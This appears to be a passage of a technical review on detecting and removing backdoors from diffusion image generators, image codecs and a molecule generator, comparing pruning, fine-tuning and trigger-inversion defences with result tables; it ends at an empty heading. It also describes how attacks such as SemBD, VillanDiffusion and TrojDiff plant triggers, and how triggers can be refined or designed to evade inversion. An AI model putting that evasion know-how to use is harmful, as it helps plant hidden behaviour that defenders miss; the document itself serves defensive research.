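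Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, say that the scores from existing methods, including all three in the table, often agree poorly with the real trigger-activated change. They estimate that change from clean data instead. For each class, they calculate the smallest shift in the features entering the classifier's final layer that would put every clean picture in that class. The attacker's class tends to need an unusually small shift, so they can identify it and fine-tune the classifier to resist that shift. An image generator has no classes, so this calculation has no direct counterpart there.

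### What changes in a diffusion model

A classifier processes each picture once, so each neuron has one activation per input. The denoising network of a diffusion model runs perhaps 50 times per picture. A channel may be busy while the network lays out the scene and quiet while it adds texture. The dormancy score therefore becomes a set of scores, one for each step t:

A_k(t) = average of h_k(x_t, t, c) over clean pictures, noise samples and captions c

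Averaging over all steps can mislead the user in two ways. If a trigger raises a channel from 0.02 to 1.6 in the first 5 of 50 steps and has no effect on it afterwards, the channel's triggered average is only 0.18, and its response score falls from 1.58 to 0.16. Conversely, a channel with a clean activation of 0.9 in two steps and 0.01 in the rest averages less than 0.05. Fine-pruning may remove it as dormant, although the image may depend on its activity in those two steps. Using the highest clean score over the steps instead of the average would protect such a channel.

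An image generator also needs more varied clean data than a classifier, because a classifier may handle only ten kinds of object, while people may ask an image generator for almost anything. If the clean captions never mention lettering or hands, channels that matter only for those will look dormant and may be pruned, and the damage may go unnoticed until someone asks for an image that includes them.

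It is also harder to decide when to stop pruning a diffusion model than a classifier. *Diff-Cleanse* (2024) notes that most backdoor defences assume a model that predicts class probabilities, whereas a diffusion model predicts noise. The user therefore has no accuracy figure to track while pruning. The training loss on clean pictures is the natural substitute and takes little compute to measure, but a small rise in error at each sampling step can add up over 50 steps. FID is closer to what the user cares about, but it requires many generated pictures. Producing 10,000 pictures in 50 steps each takes 500,000 runs of the network at every pruning level, whereas checking a classifier's accuracy on 10,000 pictures takes only 10,000 runs.

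Chou and colleagues adapted ANP, a classifier method, to diffusion models by disturbing the weights and measuring how close the output came to the attacker's target picture. They could do this because they had planted the backdoor themselves; a user who doesn't know the target can't make this comparison. *Robust Watermarks Meet Backdoored Models* (2026) studies a backdoor in the image encoder of a latent diffusion model, which hides watermarks from a detector. It tests dormancy pruning, CLP and ANP. For ANP, it replaces the classifier's loss with the encoder's reconstruction error, which measures how much a picture changes when it is encoded and decoded. It judges normal function by how often the detector still recognises watermarked pictures. In *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models* (2024), the diffusion model prepares pictures for a classifier, so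 class accuracy can still be used as a measure.

Choosing which layer to prune is another problem. Liu and colleagues could prune the last convolutional layer of a classifier because that layer holds its most abstract features. In a U-Net, the most abstract features are near the middle, and the last layers turn features back into fine detail. In newer models that use transformers, the nearest equivalent to a channel is a hidden neuron in one of the blocks, and pruning methods for transformers are less developed. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* presents preliminary evidence that pruning can remove backdoors from transformers that classify images.

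### Evidence that triggers shift activations

Activation-based pruning can work on an image generator only if the trigger changes the activations in a recognisable way. The best evidence that triggers do this comes from NaviT2I, a 2025 method that detects triggered prompts but removes no neurons. In *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation*, Zhai, Li and colleagues blanked out one word or word fragment at a time in prompts to four backdoored text-to-image models. They measured how the share of neurons above a set activation level changed at each denoising step. Removing the trigger changed this share more than removing an ordinary word, and the difference was clearest in the first few steps.

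The difference was large for two backdoors in which the trigger largely determined the output, and smaller for two subtler ones, which alter only part of a picture or replace one object with another.

NaviT2I uses this to test each prompt. The software runs only the first denoising step, once for the full prompt and then again with each meaningful word blanked out in turn. For each word, it adds up the average change in activation in every layer and divides the total by how much the text encoding changed. A word scores highly if blanking it changes the activations more than the change in the encoding would suggest. The software flags the prompt if its highest score stands out from the scores of its other words more than is usual in a set of clean prompts.

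Across eight attacks on Stable Diffusion, a triggered prompt scored higher than a clean one 96.3% of the time on average, compared with 78.0% for the best existing detector. The lowest of the eight was 85.5%, for EvilEdit, which replaces objects. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, which uses a transformer, the figures were 99.9% and 82.8% for two backdoors, so the effect is not limited to U-Nets.

This supports part of the premise behind pruning, because it shows that text triggers measurably change activations, even in the first step. But NaviT2I adds up the changes over whole layers, and the same total could come from one strongly affected channel or from thousands of slightly affected ones. Only the first case would suit pruning. The results also don't show whether the affected neurons were dormant on clean prompts, as fine-pruning assumes.

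Measuring at the first step also has a practical advantage for the response score. If the clean and triggered runs start from the same noise, any difference in activation at that step comes from the prompt alone. By later steps the two partly finished pictures have diverged, so some of the difference in activation comes from the pictures themselves. A tester could avoid this by feeding the same noisy picture to the network in both runs at every step.

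Zhai and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the early effect. For a well-trained model, they show that the difference between the noise predicted for two prompts, c and c′, has an upper limit of the form

‖ε(x_t, t, c) − ε(x_t, t, c′)‖ ≤ O( (1/α) · exp(−1 / (2σ_t²)) )

Here σ_t is the noise level at step t, and α reflects how uncertain it is which prompt the picture belongs to. The exponential factor is about 0.61 when σ_t is 1 and about 0.000004 when it is 0.2, so the prompt quickly loses influence as the noise decreases. When prompts were switched partway through generation as a check, the finished picture matched the earlier prompt, even when that prompt had been used for fewer steps.

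A backdoor may still be detectable at later steps. Wang and colleagues compared the noise predicted at neighbouring steps and found that it changed abruptly at particular stages when the prompt contained a trigger, but stayed stable for clean prompts. Those stages would be natural places to measure activations, but finding them requires triggered prompts. An auditor might find such prompts in a service's logs, but someone with only clean data would not have them.

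The theory also doesn't transfer easily to image editors. An edited picture usually contains a lot of information about the original photograph, which makes α very small and the upper limit too loose to rule out effects at later steps. Zhai and colleagues tested only text triggers, so it remains unclear whether a trigger hidden in a photograph also shifts activations most at the start. When pruning an editor, it would be safer to score its channels at every step.

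## Tests of pruning on image generators

Chou and colleagues made an early attempt to prune a diffusion model in 2022, but their version of ANP relied on knowing the attacker's target picture, so it does not show what an ordinary user could achieve. Later tests mostly follow fine-pruning, which needs only clean data. Nearly all of these come from papers that introduce a new attack, so the researchers had little reason to tune the defence.

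### Stable Diffusion

*Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* gives the most detailed figures for an image generator, from tests of pruning on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Its attack, SemBD, uses a meaning as the trigger instead of a particular word. In one example, prompts about a cat chasing a butterfly in a garden make the model draw a scene that the attacker chose, however the user phrases them. The researchers planted the backdoor with 11 phrasings and tested it with 100 new ones.

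The table shows the effect of pruning. The researchers calculated FID from 5,000 captions in MS-COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs. A higher CLIP score means that pictures match clean prompts better.

| Pruning ratio | ASR | FID | LPIPS | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untampered model, not pruned | n/a | 24.49 | 0.00 | 26.44 |
| 0 | 100% | 23.83 | 0.33 | 25.32 |
| 0.1 | 98% | 27.06 | 0.42 | 24.49 |
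| 0.2 | 100% | 27.16 | 0.43 | 24.13 |
| 0.3 | 97% | 27.26 | 0.48 | 23.23 |
| 0.4 | 63% | 29.52 | 0.52 | 21.89 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 47.53 | 0.58 | 17.36 |
| 0.7 | 0% | 35.46 | 0.55 | 20.58 |
| 0.9 | 0% | 64.48 | 0.59 | 16.42 |

Pruning 10% of the model raised FID by 3.2 and lowered the ASR by two points, which could be due to chance with 100 test prompts. The ASR was still 97% at a pruning ratio of 0.3. It fell to 63% at 0.4 and to zero at 0.5, where FID had doubled.

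A user who followed the fine-pruning procedure and set a limit on lost quality would probably stop pruning too early. If they let FID rise by 15%, they would stop at 0.3, where the backdoor still works almost every time. If they let FID rise by 25%, they would stop at 0.4, where the backdoor still works in most cases.

Some of the fall in ASR to zero further down the table probably reflects general damage to the model rather than removal of the backdoor. An attack counts as successful only if the model draws a particular scene, and a badly damaged model may be unable to draw any scene reliably. At a ratio of 0.5, the CLIP score on clean prompts was 17.36. The untampered model's pictures scored 9.63 on the equivalent measure for triggered prompts, which presumably compares them with the unrelated text of the attacker's target. The pruned model was therefore slightly closer to ignoring its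 prompts than to following them normally.

Pruning half of the SemBD model made its ordinary pictures about as bad as those from an unpruned model backdoored with IBA, another attack in the same paper. IBA puts its backdoor in the text encoder and harms ordinary pictures in the process, leaving an FID of 48.70 and a CLIP score of 15.85.

The results section cites Liu and colleagues' method but does not specify which layers were pruned or mention fine-tuning afterwards. Pruning probably covered only part of the network, because a U-Net that lost 90% of its channels throughout would be unlikely to reach an FID of 64. Fine-tuning might have recovered some quality at the higher ratios. FID improves between pruning ratios of 0.5 and 0.7 before getting much worse, so the figures for heavily pruned models may be erratic.

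SemBD's design suggests why light pruning achieved so little. The attack changes the weights in the cross-attention layers that convert the encoded prompt into keys and values, through which the text steers the image. Its training loss sums the squared error over all output coordinates, so each row of these weights learns its own part of the attacker's scene. If the pruning covered these layers, removing 30% of the rows would leave 70% of the signal.

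Dormancy is also a poor guide to which weights carry the backdoor here. The trigger consists of ordinary things such as cats and gardens, and the attacker trains the model to respond normally when part of the scene is missing. The same weights therefore process both clean and triggered prompts, much like channel 2 in case B of the five-channel example.

In *Data-Chain Backdoor*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 to hide a pattern in its pictures of one class, golf balls. Developers often use generated pictures as extra training data, and a classifier trained on pictures from this model learns to label anything with the pattern as a golf ball. The paper is not a second test of pruning on Stable Diffusion.

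Lu and colleagues applied fine-pruning to the classifiers and left the diffusion model unpruned, so their result is evidence about pruning classifiers. Before pruning, the classifiers had an attack success rate of 63.7% for one pattern and 46.5% for another. No pruning level combined high accuracy with a low attack success rate.

Dormancy pruning would also be poorly suited to this diffusion model. The pattern appears whenever someone asks for a golf ball, so the neurons that produce it are active on ordinary prompts.

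### Image-compression networks

A learned codec compresses pictures as JPEG does, but with neural networks. An encoder turns the picture into a compact set of numbers, and a decoder reconstructs the picture from them. It is therefore an image-to-image model, though it doesn't invent new content. *Robust and Transferable Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Image Compression With Selective Frequency Prior* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes backdoors planted in the encoder, with the decoder left unchanged. One backdoor makes the compressed file many times larger, and another ruins the reconstructed picture. The trigger is very faint, with a PSNR of about 46 dB.

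One study pruned channels from the encoder's final output at ratios from 0 to 98%, using 5,000 clean photographs. Before pruning, one of its backdoored codecs had a PSNR of 30.8 dB, or a typical error of about 7 levels out of 255 per pixel. At a pruning ratio of 20%, the PSNR of reconstructed clean pictures had already fallen below 20 dB, or a typical error of more than 25 levels, which is easy to see.

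The attack still worked at the much higher pruning ratio of 50%, especially the version that ruins the picture, and the extra file size decreased only gradually. But Yu and colleagues judge the picture-ruining attack by how low the PSNR falls on triggered pictures, and pruning lowers the PSNR of every picture, so a heavily pruned codec would still seem to be under attack even with no backdoor left. Pruning can also make files larger by itself. The loss of quality at 20% is therefore better evidence against pruning than the survival of the attack at 50%.

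Codecs may be unusually sensitive to this kind of pruning because the decoder receives only the encoder's output. If a removed channel held part of the picture, the decoder cannot recover that part. By contrast, Liu and colleagues pruned more than two-thirds of a layer's neurons from their classifiers with little harm to accuracy.

Yu and colleagues also compressed the inputs, so their work allows a rough comparison of the two defences on the same type of network. On one codec design, triggered pictures took up 6.2 bits per pixel with the original attack, and compressing them first with JPEG at quality 50 reduced this to 0.8. Yu and colleagues then moved the trigger to frequencies that survive such processing and trained the encoder on blurred, noisy and compressed triggers. With this version, the same compression reduced the file size only from 6.1 to 2.5 bits per pixel. The pruning test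 used only this hardened version, so the effect of pruning on the original attack is unknown.

### A molecule generator

The clearest published example of a trade-off between removing a backdoor and preserving quality comes from a diffusion model that generates molecules. *Backdoor Attacks on Discrete Graph Diffusion Models* (Wang, Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on DiGress, which represents a molecule as a graph with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. DiGress adds noise by randomly changing the types of atoms and bonds, and a transformer learns to reverse these changes. The trigger, a small, rare fragment combined with altered starting noise, makes the model generate chemically invalid molecules.

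Wang and colleagues carried out both the pruning and fine-tuning steps of fine-pruning. They ranked the neurons using five batches of clean molecules, then fine-tuned the model on clean data for five epochs, or passes through the data. The test used molecules with up to nine atoms, not counting hydrogen.

| Pruning ratio | ASR | Valid molecules without the trigger | Failures added by the trigger |
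|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 97% | 97 points |
| 10% | 95% | 97% | 92 points |
| 20% | 67% | 97% | 64 points |
| 30% | 54% | 86% | 40 points |
| 40% | 47% | 55% | 2 points |

The last column, which is not in the paper, is the ASR minus the share of invalid molecules that the model generates without the trigger. Wang and colleagues count any invalid molecule as a successful attack, so a model that often generates invalid molecules without the trigger will have a high ASR even if its backdoor is gone.

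In the bottom row, pruning had practically removed the backdoor but had also ruined the model. The model produced invalid molecules 45% of the time without the trigger, and the ASR was 47%, so the trigger made almost no difference. Wang and colleagues describe the 47% as non-negligible and conclude that the backdoor resists pruning.

The 20% row is the most useful for a defender. A third of the attacks failed, and the share of valid molecules stayed at 97%. That is better than any result in the SemBD table, but the backdoor still worked in two thirds of the attacks. Validity is a fairly weak measure of quality, because a chemically possible molecule may still be useless.

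The difference between the two results may come from the triggers. The molecule trigger uses a fragment and a noise distribution that clean data rarely or never contain, so the model may process them with neurons that are otherwise quiet. SemBD's trigger is made of everyday subjects. If this explanation is right, dormancy pruning should work better on image generators with unusual triggers, such as a pattern in the starting noise, than on those triggered by ordinary language. The molecule model is a transformer, like many newer image generators, so the result offers some hope for pruning them. But it is a small network for a narrow task, and its outputs are either valid or invalid, while images have no such test and can deteriorate gradually.

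### Fine-tuning without pruning

Fine-pruning ends with fine-tuning on clean data, which a user could also try alone. In Liu and colleagues' classifiers, fine-tuning alone removed one backdoor completely and left two others working to differing degrees. It has consistently worked poorly on generators and other image-to-image models.

| Model | Clean fine-tuning | Attack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
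| Five denoisers (*I2I Backdoor*) | 50 epochs on 10% of the training data | SSIM with the target still 0.998 or higher |
| Diffusion model with a trigger in the starting noise | 10% of the training data | ASR near 100% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (SemBD) | All weights, or a LoRA | ASR above 90% |
| Learned image codecs | 100 epochs on 5,000 photographs | Slightly weaker at first, then stable |
| DiGress, small molecules | 100 epochs | ASR 99% |
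| DiGress, two sets of larger molecules | 100 epochs | ASR 82%, down from 87% and 85% |

Fine-tuning the denoisers for 50 epochs barely affected the backdoor or clean image quality. The SSIM between triggered outputs and the attacker's picture changed by no more than 0.0007, and clean quality changed by less than 0.01 on the same scale.

The second row comes from *Elijah* (An, Chou and colleagues, 2023), which used the attack that Chou and colleagues had introduced a year earlier. The trigger was a stop sign in the starting noise, and the target was a picture of a hat. Fine-tuning barely affected the ASR, but *Elijah*'s own method, which first reconstructs the trigger, reduced it to zero on the same model within five epochs.

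The molecule tests show the effect of pruning most directly. Fine-tuning the backdoored model for 100 epochs left an attack success rate (ASR) of 99%. Removing 20% of the neurons and fine-tuning for only five epochs reduced the ASR to 67%. Even fine-tuning on examples that paired the real trigger with normal behaviour left an ASR of 99% on the small molecules, which is surprising because a user would not normally know the trigger.

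Fine-tuning fails partly because clean data give dormant neurons no signal to change. More generally, fine-tuning moves each weight in proportion to the gradient of the clean loss. A model that already performs well on clean inputs has little loss left to reduce, so the gradients are small everywhere, including in neurons that the backdoor uses. An attacker who preserves clean quality to avoid suspicion therefore also makes the backdoor harder to remove by fine-tuning.

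The training method in *I2I Backdoor* may add to this. Whenever the backdoor update conflicted with the update for the normal task, the software removed the conflicting part of the backdoor update. What remained did not interfere with the normal task at that point in training, so later training on the normal task may do little to undo it.

These tests mostly use gentle fine-tuning. Yu and colleagues, for example, used a learning rate of 0.00001, which changes the weights very slowly. A higher rate might weaken a backdoor more but reduce image quality, so a fair test would raise the rate until clean outputs began to get worse. Until someone does this on an image generator, users who fine-tune a downloaded model on their own pictures shouldn't assume that this has removed a backdoor.

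### Measuring the cost of a repair

These studies measure loss of quality against different baselines. An and colleagues compare a repaired model's FID with that of the backdoored model, which shows the effect of the repair but leaves out any harm the attacker had already done. One of their repaired models had an FID 31% lower than before the repair, but this may mean only that the backdoored model was poor to begin with.

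A better reference is a twin model that has the same design, data and training but was never poisoned. For any score where higher is better, the user's total loss then splits into two parts:

twin − repaired = (twin − backdoored) + (backdoored − repaired)

The quality lost between a clean model and a pruned backdoored one combines the harm done by the attack and the harm done by the defence. In the SemBD test, the untampered Stable Diffusion 1.5 can serve as the clean model, because the attacker started from it. Its CLIP score was 26.44, compared with 25.32 for the backdoored model and 23.23 after pruning at a ratio of 0.3. Of the total loss of 3.21, the attack caused 1.12 and pruning caused 2.09. The same calculation with FID gives a different result because the attack slightly improved that score.

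The original model is a suitable baseline only if the attacker did nothing except plant the backdoor. Lu and colleagues also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on a small set of classes, which changes its pictures whether or not the data are poisoned. They therefore fine-tuned a clean copy in the same way, to separate the effect of the backdoor from that of the fine-tuning. The clean copy had an FID of 23.07, and the two poisoned versions had 25.23 and 24.84.

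The SemBD pruning table covers only the backdoored model, whose FID rose by about 3.4 points after 30% pruning. Pruning a clean Stable Diffusion by the same amount would show whether this loss is normal for that model. A similar rise would mean that it is, while a smaller rise would suggest that the backdoored model had come to depend more heavily on the neurons that pruning removed.

A twin is mainly useful to researchers, because a user who has a trustworthy copy of the same model could use it instead of the suspicious one.

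LPIPS can exaggerate the harm to a text-to-image model, because a small change to the weights can make the model compose a scene differently from the same starting noise, and the new picture may be just as good. In the SemBD table, the untampered model has an LPIPS of exactly 0.00, which implies that its own pictures were the reference. The backdoored model scored 0.33 before any pruning, so its pictures looked noticeably different from the untampered model's, although its FID was slightly better. LPIPS is more meaningful for an upscaler or a denoiser, where the correct output is nearly fixed.

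An average CLIP score can also hide serious damage. If 2% of the test captions asked for lettering and pruning ruined all of those pictures, lowering their CLIP score from about 26 to 10, the overall average would drop by only 0.3. Pruning the SemBD model at a ratio of 0.1 lowered the average by 0.8, so the loss of lettering could easily go unnoticed.

SemBD's false trigger rate varies with the type of clean prompt. The backdoor never activated on unrelated prompts, but it activated on 17.8% of prompts that described the trigger scene without its setting. An average over all clean prompts would be close to zero, so it would not show the higher risk for someone who often writes about cats and butterflies, the subjects of the trigger scene.

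Dormancy pruning makes this problem worse because it is likely to damage pictures of unusual subjects, which count least in an average. A useful test would report quality separately for categories such as faces, hands, lettering and rare objects, and give the worst result alongside the mean. FID is poorly suited to this because splitting 5,000 captions into 50 categories leaves only 100 pictures in each, too few for a reliable estimate. The CLIP score is computed for each picture, so it can be averaged over a small category, but it measures only whether a picture matches its prompt and may miss a badly drawn hand.

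## Pruning guided by a reconstructed trigger

Dormancy pruning has done badly on image generators partly because the defender doesn't have the trigger. Trigger inversion tries to recover the trigger by searching for an input pattern that makes the model behave as if its backdoor were active. With a classifier, the defender can try each class as the target, but an image generator can produce almost any picture, so the defender needs another way to tell whether the search has succeeded.

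A generator normally draws a different picture from each sample of starting noise. The usual sign of a backdoor is that the generator draws the same picture every time when the trigger is present, which happens if the backdoor has a fixed target. The inversion methods below address triggers added to the starting noise, and their developers tested them on three attacks: BadDiffusion, published by Chou and colleagues in 2022; VillanDiffusion, which extends BadDiffusion to more kinds of diffusion model and sampler; and TrojDiff, which can also make the model draw any picture of a chosen class, such as horses.

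### Searching for the trigger

*Diff-Cleanse* combines inversion with pruning, for models that generate pictures from noise without a prompt. The defender has the weights but knows nothing about the attack. The search starts with a random pattern r, adds it to a batch of starting noise and generates pictures from the result. CLIP converts each picture into a list of features Z, and the software adjusts r to reduce

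loss(r) = 1 − (mean cosine similarity over all pairs Z_i, Z_j) + λ · (entropy penalty)

The similarity part falls as the pictures become more alike. Clean models also produce near-identical outputs for some patterns, usually noise or a plain colour, and the penalty is meant to exclude these cases. The researchers assume that an attacker wants a recognisable picture, so they penalise any picture whose entropy, a measure of how varied its pixel values are, lies outside a broad range. Without the penalty, detection accuracy fell from 100% to 65% for BadDiffusion, from 97% to 51% for VillanDiffusion and from 100% to 75% for TrojDiff.

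The researchers call this search black-box because it needs only the images the model generates. It uses the noising formula to calculate how to change r, instead of backpropagating through the network. On CIFAR-10 models, the search took two to eight minutes on one GPU.

The software then checks whether the model's outputs are suspiciously similar. It counts two pictures as near-duplicates if their cosine similarity exceeds 0.9, and flags the model if near-duplicates make up at least half of the batch. The batch has 100 pictures for 32×32 models and 20 for 256×256 models. Across 177 clean and 196 backdoored models, detection accuracy was between 97% and 100% for every combination of attack and model type. The reconstructed triggers produced the attacker's target 71% to 100% of the time.

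### Scoring channels by gradient

With a trigger in hand, the defender could rank channels by how much their activations change when it is present. The introduction to *Diff-Cleanse* describes its targets as channels that the trigger activates, but the software never ranks activations. Its scores come from gradients. For channel i with weights θ_ik, the score is

I_i = Σ_k | θ_ik · Σ_t ∂L_t/∂θ_ik |

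where L_t is the error in the predicted noise at step t. Each term estimates how much the error would change if that weight were zero. The sum over t covers only the noisiest 50 of 1,000 steps, though other cut-offs worked about as well.

The software computes the score once with clean inputs and once with the reconstructed trigger added. A backdoored network's prediction for a triggered input contains part of the trigger as well as the noise, so the error is large and its gradient is steepest for the weights responsible. Suppose a channel has weights of 0.5 and −0.2. With gradients of 0.4 and 0.3 on triggered inputs, its score is |0.5 × 0.4| + |−0.2 × 0.3| = 0.26. With gradients of 0.02 and 0.01 on clean inputs, its score is 0.012. The software ranks the channel by the difference, about 0.25.

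The gradient score estimates how much the network's output depends on a channel, whereas an activation score measures only how strongly the channel responds. A channel that responds strongly to the trigger but has no influence on later layers would have a high activation score and a gradient score near zero. A channel that serves both the backdoor and normal generation ranks lower because its clean score counts against it.

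In each layer, *Diff-Cleanse* then deletes the 1% to 2% of channels with the largest difference. The researchers pruned all layers because the best pruning ratio varied widely between attacks when they pruned only the deep ones.

Deleting the channels, rather than only setting them to zero, seems to matter. When the researchers zeroed trigger-sensitive channels in one model, the backdoor changed form, and the target picture began to appear without the trigger. They also found that backdoors tended to return during fine-tuning after zeroing. One likely reason is that fine-tuning can rebuild weights that are still in the network, but not deleted ones.

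### Repairing the pruned model

The last stage is fine-tuning on clean pictures, with an added term in the loss:

loss = ‖ε − ε_new(x_t, t)‖² + ‖ε_old(x_t, t) − ε_new(x_t, t)‖²

The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second keeps the pruned model's predictions (ε_new) close to those of the backdoored model before pruning (ε_old). The backdoored model can serve as a teacher because the inputs contain no trigger and the model retains what it learned from its full training set.

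The defender can generate the clean data with the backdoored model, so real photographs aren't needed. The researchers generated 6,000 pictures for models trained on CIFAR-10 or on the face photographs in CelebA, and 3,000 for models trained on the larger faces in CelebA-HQ. Real pictures gave similar results in the two models where the researchers compared them. Fine-tuning ran for 40 epochs, which took about 40 minutes on CIFAR-10, compared with 18 to 51 hours to train the backdoored models.

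The added term reduces the loss of image quality and does not affect backdoor removal. In all eight groups of models tested, the ASR fell by the same amount with or without the term, but FID rose less with it. For BadDiffusion on CIFAR-10, FID rose by 4.0 with the term and 5.8 without it.

The table gives the main results as changes because the paper does not list the values before and after. The last column shows Diff-Pruning, a comparison method that uses no trigger and deletes the channels that contribute least to clean generation.

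| Attack | Model | Fall in ASR | Rise in FID, Diff-Cleanse | Rise in FID, Diff-Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | CIFAR-10 | 100 points | 3.50 | 8.37 |
| BadDiffusion | CelebA-HQ | 100 points | 3.14 | 8.03 |
| VillanDiffusion | CIFAR-10, fast samplers | 96 points | 2.76 | 4.38 |
| VillanDiffusion | CelebA-HQ, fast samplers | 93 points | 3.99 | 6.82 |
| VillanDiffusion | CIFAR-10, score-based model | 94 points | 3.62 | 7.89 |
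| VillanDiffusion | CelebA-HQ, latent model | 96 points | 3.83 | 6.45 |
| TrojDiff | CIFAR-10 | 100 points | 4.05 | 6.44 |
| TrojDiff | CIFAR-10, fast sampler | 91 points | 2.84 | 8.49 |
| TrojDiff | CelebA | 89 points | 3.16 | 5.51 |
| TrojDiff | CelebA, fast sampler | 78 points | 3.95 | 7.02 |

The researchers report that both methods removed the backdoors completely, so the smaller falls presumably mean that those attacks were weaker to begin with. The loss of image quality is harder to judge, because a rise of 3.5 in FID is minor for a model that starts at 25 and serious for one that starts at 4.

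They also chose the smallest pruning ratio that eliminated each backdoor. An ordinary user would not know the real trigger and would have to choose the ratio using the reconstructed one.

*Diff-Cleanse* withstood an adaptive attack that retrained the backdoor with a penalty on the difference between the model's outputs for clean and triggered inputs. At the two milder settings, it removed the backdoor and FID rose by 3.8 and 3.0. At the strongest setting, training failed. This is a fairly weak test, because a backdoor needs those outputs to differ. Penalising the inner channels would have been a better way to try to hide them.

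### Repair by retraining

Elijah, the 2023 method from An and colleagues, also reconstructs a trigger but deletes nothing. Its search uses only the first denoising step. The network's noise prediction M averages out to about zero over many samples of ordinary noise, whereas a planted trigger shifts the average in its own direction. The software therefore looks for a pattern τ that minimises

‖ mean of M(ε + τ) − λτ ‖

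with λ set to 0.5. An and colleagues found this value by trial. A formula that other researchers later derived for BadDiffusion explains it:

λ_t = √(1 − ᾱ_t) / (1 + √α_t)

Here α_t, the noising factor for a single step, stays close to 1, and ᾱ_t is close to 0 at the noisiest step, so the result is almost exactly one half.

The repair trains the model on a loss with three terms. The first makes its predictions for triggered noise match a frozen copy's predictions for clean noise. The second keeps its predictions for clean noise close to the frozen copy's, and the third is the ordinary training loss on clean pictures. In the main example, this reduced the ASR to zero within five epochs, using 10% of the original training data. Training on pictures generated by the backdoored model worked as well as training on real ones.

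Across seven groups of models, the ASR fell by 96% to 100%, and FID rose by an average of about 3% (reported as 0.03). This is a relative change, so it can't be compared with the FID rises for *Diff-Cleanse*. The average includes the latent model whose FID improved by 31%. In the other six groups, FID rose by about 8.5% on average, and by 17% in two of them.

An and colleagues also repaired an inpainting model whose trigger was in the damaged input picture. They report that this removed the backdoor completely and left inpainting ability almost unchanged, but they give no figures. Of the models they tested, this one is the closest to an image editor.

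### Separating the trigger from the pruning

Elijah's success suggests that knowing the trigger matters more than pruning. The ablations give that reading partial support.

| Method | Trigger reconstructed? | Channels deleted | Backdoor | Reported FID cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning | No | None | Survives | n/a |
| Diff-Pruning | No | 5% to 13% per layer | Removed | 6.9 points on average |
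| Elijah | Yes | None | Removed, almost completely in one group | 3% on average |
| Diff-Cleanse | Yes | 1% to 2% per layer | Removed | 3.5 points on average |

Pruning without a trigger also removed these backdoors, but Diff-Pruning had to delete several times as many channels and raised FID by about twice as much. When it deleted only 2% of channels, the backdoor stayed largely intact. The trigger is therefore mainly useful for identifying the few channels to delete.

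Pruning can work even with a weak reconstructed trigger. In one ablation, *Diff-Cleanse* pruned with inverted triggers of varying strength, including some that rarely activated the backdoor, and the attack success rate with the real trigger still fell close to zero.

Elijah's ablation shows a danger of relying on a single trigger. When An and colleagues left out the ordinary training loss and used only the two terms that compare the model with its frozen copy, the planted trigger stopped working after 20 updates. The backdoor remained, though, and a second search found another pattern that still produced the target. Deleting channels might be less prone to this, since several triggers could rely on the same channels. *Diff-Cleanse* doesn't test this, because it measures removal only with the planted trigger. Running the search again on the pruned model would be a better check.

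No experiment compares the two repairs on the same models with the same reconstructed trigger. The benchmark by Lin and colleagues includes Elijah but not *Diff-Cleanse*. All the evidence in the table concerns triggers in the starting noise. Pruning without a reconstructed trigger did much worse against SemBD, whose trigger is the meaning of a prompt.

### Triggers that are hard to reconstruct

Elijah's search is less reliable than its original tests suggested. An and colleagues reported perfect detection and complete backdoor removal for a latent model attacked with VillanDiffusion. *Diff-Cleanse* reports that, on the same kind of model, Elijah's detection accuracy was 50% and its reconstructed triggers never produced the target.

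*A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (Truong and Le, 2025) reports a similar weakness. Its method, PureDiffusion, extends the search from the first denoising step to the first 50. It first looks for a pattern that shifts the network's predictions by the expected amount at each step, then refines the pattern so that two different noise samples lead to similar predictions. Calculating the expected shifts requires the model's noise schedule. A defender who can't see the schedule can plant their own trigger in a copy of the model and measure the shifts instead, because the shifts barely depend on the trigger.

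Truong and Le compared PureDiffusion with Elijah and *TERD* (2024), another inversion method, on 200 backdoored and 100 clean CIFAR-10 models. The default triggers were simple, such as a white box or a small stop sign. The difficult ones included warning signs and a larger stop sign. The table gives the share of backdoored models that each method detected.

| Attack | Trigger | Elijah | TERD | PureDiffusion |
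|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | Default | 89% | 96% | 100% |
| BadDiffusion | Difficult | 25% | 12% | 93% |
| TrojDiff | Default | 43% | 93% | 100% |
| TrojDiff | Difficult | 16% | 65% | 98% |
| VillanDiffusion | Default | 12% | 89% | 100% |
| VillanDiffusion | Difficult | 8% | 6% | 76% |

When the trigger was the large stop sign and the target was a hat, the patterns that Elijah and TERD reconstructed never produced the hat in a standard diffusion model, while PureDiffusion's pattern produced it 69% of the time. The older methods also performed poorly when the attacker had poisoned only about 10% of the training data. PureDiffusion detects backdoors but does not remove them. A defender would have to pass the reconstructed trigger to a separate repair method, and Truong and Le did not test that combination.

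Attackers can also choose targets and triggers that break the assumptions behind these tests. PureDiffusion checks both the similarity of the outputs and the statistics of the reconstructed trigger. When a backdoor had three targets, the similarity check alone detected 52% of backdoored models. When the trigger closely resembled ordinary noise, the trigger check alone detected 24%. Using both checks detected at least 97% in each case. *Diff-Cleanse* relies on output similarity. With three equally common targets, the largest group would probably contain only a third of the pictures, below the method's threshold of half.

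The same search can help an attacker. In nearly half of the cases tested, PureDiffusion's reconstructed trigger worked better than the planted one. Truong and Le then used the search to refine known triggers. A refined trigger reached an ASR of 100% after 20 epochs of backdoor training, while the original reached about 90% after 100 epochs. A repaired model that ignores the planted trigger may therefore still respond to a refined one, so a thorough test would include both.

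Newer attacks aim to evade inversion. *TooBad* (Truong and Le, 2026) reports that an attack with an imperceptible trigger easily evades current defences. *BadRSSD* (2026) reports that TERD fails against its attack because TERD assumes a fixed, structured trigger in the pixels. Watermark triggers for image editors may also be hard to reconstruct. A tool like StegaStamp adapts its pattern to each photograph, so a search for one pattern that works on every photograph could miss it.

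### Starting from a triggered prompt

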